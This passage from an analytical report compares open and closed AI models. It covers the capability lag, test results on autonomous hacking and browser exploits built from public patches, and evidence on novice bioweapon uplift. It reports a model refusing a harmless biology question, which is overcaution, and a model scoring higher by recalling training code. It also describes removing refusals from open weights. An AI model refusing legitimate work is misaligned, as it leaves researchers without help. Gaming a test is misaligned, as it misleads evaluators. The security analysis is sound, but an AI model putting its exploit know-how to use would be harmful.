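Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the lag itself, whereas contamination can only make it look shorter. Cloutier and colleagues describe distillation as one way rivals reproduce a new advance, along with working out what the leading company did and repeating it.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can bring an open model close to the frontier but not ahead of it. The developer has to wait until the stronger model is available, then collect answers, train and test. The developer can also copy only the skills that appear in those answers, so filters that block hacking requests make hacking skill harder to distil.

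GLM-5.3 followed the restricted release of Mythos Preview within five months, even though keeping a model from the public should slow copying further. GLM-5.3's exploit-building skills may have come from Z.ai's own research or from the answers of other closed models, including Fable 5. This suggests that restricting one model does not guarantee a long lag, but it cannot show how long the lag would have been if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone.

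### Whether the gap is closing

AISI's figures are the best evidence that the lag has shortened, at least for hacking, because AISI measured both periods itself. Its figure fell substantially, from 6–10 months to 4–7, but the later one is based on two models, neither of which had matched the large jumps closed models made in April 2026.

Cloutier and colleagues see a faster and more general trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which introduced step-by-step reasoning, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the AI agent era. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

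Three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the firm's own tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so if the era starts there instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Closed developers were also releasing models much more often by then, about every 51 days compared with every 120 in the previous era, so they had already released newer models by the time an open model matched the first one of the era.

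A trend line on a single index can be even more misleading. In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until the lag reached zero, which gave the date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). Dborin did not believe the forecast and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. On 3 December, the forecast date, Raschka's measurement of the lag on the related index was 93 days.

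Mozilla's figures lead to a similar extrapolation. The length of task that open models can handle has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of 0.8 doublings. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027, though Dborin's example is a reason not to rely on that date.

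The choice of starting date can reverse the trend. On the index that yaroslavvb used, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, so it appears to shrink when measured from there to GLM-5.2's 3.4 months. By threshold timing across the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest only a few weeks later, around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and has widened since. Raschka's release-day figures have no obvious direction: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's averages of 3.5 and four months are too close to show a trend, given their uncertainty and a change in method.

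The general lag appears to have fluctuated around a few months since 2024, while the lag in coding, and probably in hacking, appears to have shortened. Even if the lag in months holds steady, the difference in ability can grow when models improve faster. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag equals nearly 5 points. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so for them the same lag equaled 2 points.

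### Reaching a home computer

The lag ends when an open model's weights become public, but most people could not run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single gaming chip matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The chip, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. That July the South Korean company LG had released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer.

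The lag may also be longer for the models of 2026. Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 was three to seven months behind the closed frontier, that would put a home computer about two years behind. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each, and GLM-5.2 is roughly twelve times that size. Compression alone will not make it fit, so developers would have to build a much smaller model that performs as well.

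## What open models can do in hacking and cyber defence

A lag of a few months matters only if an open model can do serious damage when it arrives. Hacking provides unusually good evidence on this because testers can attack a copy of real software and see whether the attack works. Three strong open-weight models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came out within eleven weeks in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 could handle parts of an attack cheaply. By October, researchers had used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits against current versions of the Firefox browser.

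### Short tasks, a simulated company and a browser engine

An attacker needs several skills, and each of the main tests covers only some of them. AISI's 70 short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking weak encryption. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task.

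AISI's simulated corporate attack, The Last Ones, tests whether a model can combine such skills over a long period. The model starts with access to a network of about 20 computers and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI runs each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and records how far it gets.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which concentrates on writing exploits. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it does not have to discover the flaw. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can. A grading program runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points. The lowest points are for reaching the faulty code and crashing V8, and the highest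 is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. The score is the share of all available points:

score = points earned / (41 × 16)

Two models can both score about 50%, one by getting halfway with every flaw and the other by taking full control with half of them and failing completely with the rest. An attacker would much prefer the second model, so the number of flaws that lead to code execution matters as much as the score.

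There is less evidence on how well models find new flaws. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview measured how well models write exploits.

### GLM-5.2

In its July 2026 report, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. The closed models ran without their external filters.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
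| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as many points as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, both of which were already on general sale. Some of the early excitement about the model was therefore excessive, at least for exploit writing. Axios had said that it rivalled those two models as an agent at roughly half the cost. The ranking of the closed models also differs between the two tests. Mythos Preview is far ahead at exploits and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at puzzles, so no single score measures overall hacking ability.

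In AISI's simulated company, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. A full run through the simulation cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On short tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker but cost $1.19 for a full run. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker with a private copy would pay for hardware instead.

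At those prices, one run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 runs with V4-Pro. Whether the extra runs would help an attacker depends on why V4-Pro fails. If each run has a 2% chance of success, 71 runs give a 76% chance of at least one success. If V4-Pro lacks a skill that one of the steps requires, it will fail at that step every time.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the strongest closed models.

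| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

K3's whole ExploitBench score came from the lower milestones. K3 often got part of the way towards controlling V8, but it never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run commands. Anyone who wanted a finished browser exploit in July still needed a closed model or a human expert.

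The results from the simulated company were more concerning. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs and reached about step 15 on average in the other nine. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended business network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the simulation, the most reliable of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

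One success in ten is a very rough measurement, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. But a criminal who attacks many companies does not need a reliable tool. If K3 succeeded 10% of the time, someone who tried it on ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.9^10).

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In its announcement of 14 August, it compared the model with Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported these scores:

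| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws in real code. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on this but was much worse at turning flaws into attacks. Given four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

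In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues noted in Anthropic's analysis twelve days later. When Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). That difference is small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, but to have remained behind the one from June.

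Anthropic has an interest in the result, so its analysis needs support from other testers. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, provided some on 30 October. In its ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels with eight of the 41 flaws, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Seven of the eight exploits allowed arbitrary code execution, and the other gave control over which instruction the program would run next. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest level with one flaw and GLM-5.2 with none.

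The whole test of GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours of computing. That is about $85 for each of the eight exploits at the highest level, including the cost of the failures.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks in which it had to choose its own route, coordinate several steps and recover from mistakes. The model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular saw closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

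### Why scores for the same model differ

In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers then checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grading program on 32 of the 41 tasks.

The institute changed three settings at once. Two let the models see their earlier reasoning as they worked, and the third explicitly switched on their reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points, nearly fourteen times its first result, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. The institute could not determine how much each setting contributed. A government relying on the first test alone would have concluded that the new model was almost harmless.

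These are the ExploitBench scores from the different testers, converted to percentages:

| Model | Z.ai | US testing body, CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 21%, then 24% in the joint test with AISI | 18%, then 21% with new settings |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32%, in the joint test | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 57% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 61%, best of three tries | 4%, then 52% with new settings |
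| Mythos 5 | 78% | – | – |

CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is the highest partly because it gave the model three tries at each flaw and counted the best, whereas the Japanese institute normally allowed one. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent try has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three. CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview in July, but this does not show that GLM-5.3 is better unless both models had the same number of tries.

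Both ways of counting are valid. A single try measures how reliable a model is, while the best result from several tries is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, since the attacker can discard the failures.

A model can also score higher on a test by remembering code from its training. In one of its tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the company examined, according to Pogorelec. Sometimes it provided an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed a flaw that the model had already found. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, and closed models do it too. Remembered code would be much less useful to an attacker looking for flaws in private or newly written code.

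ExploitBench has a similar weakness because the software flaws it uses are already public. A better test would use flaws made public after the models were trained.

### Firefox fixes before they reach users

Epoch AI ran such a test in the autumn. Anyone can read Firefox's source code, including fixes that Mozilla has published but not yet sent to users. A fix can reveal the flaw it corrects, and users remain vulnerable until they get the update. Security specialists call this period the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take rare expertise and a lot of time, so few attackers could do it.

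*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 exploited the patch gap in all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, the model used only information available when that version came out. It built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

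The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including running early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A small-time criminal might not pay that much to get started, but a well-funded group could, and each later attack would cost far less.

The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished second flaw. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

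GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on that attempt too. They do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a more capable open model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and its weights came out five days after their article.

Closed models could already turn patches into working exploits. From 18 recent Firefox patches, Claude Mythos Preview built eight exploits that achieved code execution, according to Anthropic. This success rate can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's, because Anthropic counted individual patches while Epoch AI counted whole releases. A release contains many fixes, and an attacker needs only one that leads to a working exploit. Mythos Preview also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is not public. Withholding source code is therefore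 only a partial defence against the strongest models, though Epoch AI has not tested open models on software without public source code.

Faster updates are the most direct remedy. Suppose Mozilla publishes fixes at a steady rate, each fix goes out in the next release, users install it immediately, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. With a release every four weeks, the average fix would leave users exposed for about 12 days. With weekly releases, the average would be 1.8 days, or three days if the attacker needed only 12 hours.

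Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Firefox moved to a faster cycle in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Mozilla keeps its reports on security bugs private until most users have the update, but the repaired code can still reveal the flaw. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, which would require open-source projects to do some of their work in private.

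### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones has no human defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also ensured that a route through the network exists. Real companies vary widely in all these respects, so even completing the whole simulation is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded bank.

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each step of an attack and stop it when they do. An attacker would then get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95^32). If the model completes the attack in one of ten runs when nobody is watching, detection would lower its success rate to about 2%. At $46 a run, the price of GLM-5.2 in the simulation, each success would cost roughly $2,400, plus the cost of first getting into each network. Detection would stop most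 attacks that would otherwise succeed, but the rest could still be profitable.

The real chance of detection is unknown. A model that learns to work quietly might set off fewer alarms than in these simulations, where it has no reason to be careful, but defenders can also use AI to watch their networks.

ExploitBench tests V8 without the other defences of a complete browser. Browsers confine web pages in a sandbox, which limits the damage an exploit can do, so an attacker who takes control of V8 still has to escape the sandbox. The Firefox experiment is stronger evidence because GLM-5.3 had to defeat the protections of a whole browser, although no security team was watching.

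A test with poor tools or settings can also make an open model look less dangerous than it is, as the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 did. The institute's report warns against concluding that a model lacks an ability just because it failed under one set of conditions, according to 日本時事新聞.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An agent here is software that gives a model tools and lets it act. This software can be open-source even when the model is closed, so the finding is good evidence that attackers are automating their work, but it does not by itself show that they relied on open-weight models.

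Attackers have installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers, according to 日本時事新聞. The owner of the hijacked account then pays for the hardware, so the rent for a large server is less of a barrier to criminals. They still have to find and keep control of machines powerful enough to run the model.

Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, 39 days after its weights came out. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made this point and thought it weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks, like the absence of a catastrophe, is weaker evidence about quieter crime, since victims may take months to discover a break-in.

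The public record also makes closed models look more dangerous than open ones, because no company can compile reports on how people misuse private copies of open models such as GLM-5.3. Saxe cites Anthropic's reports on criminals who used its models for hacking and on the first espionage campaign that AI largely carried out.

Saxe expects open models to change criminal hacking mainly by helping with many tasks at once. Criminals already buy stolen access, malicious software and payment services from one another, and no single task holds most of them back. If an attack consists of five tasks that cost the same amount, a tool that makes one of them free saves 20%, while an agent that halves the cost of all five saves 50%. Tests of a single skill, such as exploit writing, could miss much of that saving.

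### Finding and repairing flaws with open models

Defenders can use the same abilities. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defence and argued that the world needs "an open shield". It reported that the model had found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 widely used software projects, including operating systems and browser engines, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

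Reports differ on how severe the flaws are. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high in severity, while Axios reports more than 1,000 as critical or high. The difference matters to maintainers with limited time, who can often put off fixing a medium flaw but not a critical one. Maintainers later downgraded many of the flaws that Claude had rated as serious, so people who know the code also need to check Z.ai's ratings.

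Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model at their maintainers' request. This may help volunteers who could not afford a commercial scanner, but somebody still has to check the results. According to noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 crashes that yielded only nine new flaws once people had checked them. Newer models may produce fewer useless results, but checking what a free scan finds can still take a small project many hours.

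Defenders with access to the best closed models have stronger tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes to Mozilla, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and built 948 exploits that give an ordinary user greater control of the machine.

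The test results could help defenders decide which flaws to repair first. Companies usually rank flaws by technical severity, by whether attackers have already used them and by an estimate of whether they soon will. These measures don't show whether a particular AI model can already exploit a flaw, and Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes adding that information, according to 日本時事新聞. When a new open model exploits a flaw in a test, a company would check whether it uses the affected version of the software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether the patch is installed. The institute has not yet tested whether this would help companies prioritise repairs better, and it warns them not to postpone a repair merely because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

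## How much open models help with biological weapons

Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3's hacking skill by having it attack a real browser in an offline test environment. There is no equivalent test for biological weapons, because nobody should build a weapon to find out whether a model helps. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes for parts of the work, and much of the disagreement is about how well the results predict how much a model would help with the whole job.

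### Knowledge and the other barriers

A language model mostly supplies knowledge, but making a biological weapon also requires practical laboratory skill, materials, equipment, and enough money and organisation to keep a secret project going. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, only one of which is knowledge of the field. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, yet its biological attacks apparently killed nobody.

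If an attacker has to get past every barrier, the chance of success is a product:

*p* = *k* × *s* × *m* × *o*

Here *k* is the chance of having the necessary knowledge, and *s*, *m* and *o* are the chances of then having the laboratory skill, the materials and the organisation. If, purely for illustration, these are 20%, 5%, 10% and 10%, the attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A model that raises *k* to 80% makes success four times as likely, but the attacker still fails 9,996 times in 10,000.

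A model may lower more than one barrier. It can suggest why an experiment failed, as a mentor would, and it might eventually run laboratory robots. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which include a simulation of how much laboratory work on harmless organisms the model can do alone.

### Question tests and expert red-teaming

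The best-known question-based test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment went wrong. They involve methods with both medical and harmful uses but exclude openly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. On a question with four statements, a random guess is correct one time in sixteen.

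| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with web search | 5.1% |
| Experts with web search | 21.6% |
| Novices with web search and mid-2025 models | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.5, tested in April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in autumn 2026 | About 61% |

The last score, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), is for a version without external filters and excludes questions the model refused. The model scored only about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did worse on two other biology tests, so SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability.

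Question tests cost little to run, are easy to repeat, and let researchers compare open and closed models directly. But they measure the quality of a model's advice, and a novice may not know what to ask, recognize a wrong answer, or be able to follow a right one. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between such scores and an estimate of real danger.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how useful its help would be to an attacker. SecureBio (2026) assessed GPT-5.5 using three biologists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, who spent about 22 hours with the model. It usually discussed sensitive subjects in general terms and withheld practical details. The biologists thought this probably made it less useful to novices, but that experienced scientists could still benefit from its help with planning.

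They also had trouble assessing GPT-5.5's knowledge of their own specialities, because it kept refusing to answer. Someone with their own copy of an open model can remove its refusals, so a reassuring result for a closed model may not apply to an open model with the same knowledge.

Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly, by comparing people who have a model with similar people who have ordinary resources. Two large trials published in February 2026 used models from the same period but had very different results.

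### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer computer tasks, each either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complicated tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

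Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This weakens the case that an open model of mid-2025 ability added much danger, since closed models were already giving similar answers. The stronger filters of 2026 may not fail as easily.

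The written results depend on only ten people, and everyone knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected their effort. More importantly, nobody in this study did any laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested the same question with people in a real laboratory. The trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, is the largest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, from around Boston. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

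Participants in the trial could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless research virus. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which supplies to use. The AI group had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, so the trial is a reasonable guide to unfiltered open models of similar ability.

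The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

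Completion rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI had nearly doubled the actual rate, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the change. It would have missed even a rise to about 17% more than a quarter of the time.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but it makes a fourfold gain like the one in the computer study unlikely. People with AI also got further even when they did not finish a task. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than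 without it completed the step.

The two trials used different tasks, participants and scoring, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is not an exact measure of the barrier posed by hands-on work. It is still good evidence that people did not easily turn written answers into laboratory results. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique instead of just describing it.

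Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies, so they did not test whether AI helps people obtain them. They also did not test whether AI helps people combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and study between sessions, which the trial did not allow.

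### Bad advice from older models

SecureBio and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which is another reason for the weak results (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one task, the models recommended both the wrong materials and the wrong method. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

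Better models would make little difference if poor lab technique had caused most of the failures in the trial, but newer models could help more to the extent that wrong advice caused them. Hong and colleagues had already noticed wrong recommendations in the same kind of task. They also found that people with AI asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to choose the right ones.

Nobody knows how much more help 2026 models would give, because a novice can still ruin an experiment with perfect instructions. Repeating the trial with current models would answer this much better than another question-and-answer test.

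### Open models compared with the models in the trials

The laboratory trial used only closed models, so the evidence on open ones is less direct. In August 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI's worst-case study found that gpt-oss was close to o3 in biology. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, close to GPT-5.2 in overall ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost four months after the trial ended, so anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable overall than any the novices used.

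Overall ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, but more specific tests give similar results. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, as The Next Web reported, and the model refused none of the sensitive biology tasks. On a graduate-level science test that includes biology, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and GPT-5.5 at 96%. On harder science olympiad problems, they scored 75% and 79%.

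CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions, and it answered more often and in more detail than American models did. The testers did not check whether the answers were correct. That omission is important given the wrong advice in the laboratory trial, because a detailed but mistaken answer may hinder an attacker.

Some biologists already prefer open models for ordinary research. In an informal test, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) had a molecular biologist grade answers to one harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both scored 85% at their highest settings, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question graded by one person is too little evidence to rank the models, but the refusal shows that strict safeguards can block legitimate work.

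In 2025, the closed developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger biological safeguards. They did so because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices create biological weapons, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI said it was worried about helping "people with minimal expertise", as quoted in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). Anthropic based its decision partly on its own trials, in which Claude Opus 4 noticeably improved novices' plans for acquiring a weapon. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten people.

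The three companies acted because they could not show that their models were safe, although none had shown that its model was dangerous. Safety is becoming harder to show. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

Under the same standard, open-model developers would have to rule out serious help to novices before publishing weights as capable as GLM-5.2's. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for that model. Either the American companies were too cautious in 2025 or some open developers have since been too casual. The laboratory trial gives some support to the view that the companies were too cautious about the models of summer 2025, though it ended only after Anthropic had made its decision.

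### Specialised biological tools

Besides language models, scientists use specialised AI models, trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, to predict how a protein will fold or to design a new one. These tools help develop drugs and vaccines. Researchers have also used them to design a significantly altered virus, though it infects only bacteria.

Most of these tools are already open. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* reports that only 3% of the 375 tools researchers surveyed had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools had both traits. Safeguards can also fail once users have the weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which researchers overcame one tool's data filtering by training the tool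 further.

These tools are the best biological case for the futility argument, because rules for a few developers of closed language models do not apply to them. But they have mainly been useful to people with scientific training, and a design on a computer does not remove the other barriers to making a weapon.

General-purpose models are making the tools easier to use, because AI agents can operate them for people. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 understood the tools well, although it refused most of the sensitive tasks in that test. Agents may also be able to rebuild tools that scientists withhold. When SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to rebuild published biological models from the papers alone, it reached 78% to 107% of the original results. Once an open model can do the same, keeping a tool's weights private will offer less protection if a published paper fully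 describes the tool.

### Small effects and rare disasters

People who think the danger is low can point to the laboratory trial, in which AI did not measurably help novices complete the main tasks, even with the filters off and a stocked laboratory provided. The best estimate of its benefit was modest. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete those tasks, about five times the share who did. That gap is a good reason to distrust confident predictions based on question-and-answer tests.

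The reply is that the models were old and that a rare success could kill a great many people. The earlier example shows why a modest effect need not be reassuring. Suppose that 100 groups attempt an attack each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack kills a million people. If AI multiplies the chance of success, the results are:

| Effect of AI | Chance of a successful attack in a year | Expected deaths a year |
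|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1.42 times, the trial's best estimate | 1.4% | 14,200 |
| 2.62 times, the top of its range | 2.6% | 26,200 |
| 4 times | 3.9% | 40,000 |

Using the trial's best estimate, no attack succeeds in more than 98 years out of 100, but AI still adds 4,200 expected deaths a year. Both sides could accept every figure in that row and still describe the danger differently. However, the figures for attackers and victims are invented, and the result depends on them as much as on the trial. If only one group tried each year, AI would add 42 expected deaths. Greenblatt's estimate that open models would cause 100,000 extra deaths a year rests on the same kind of judgements, which experiments with students can't check.

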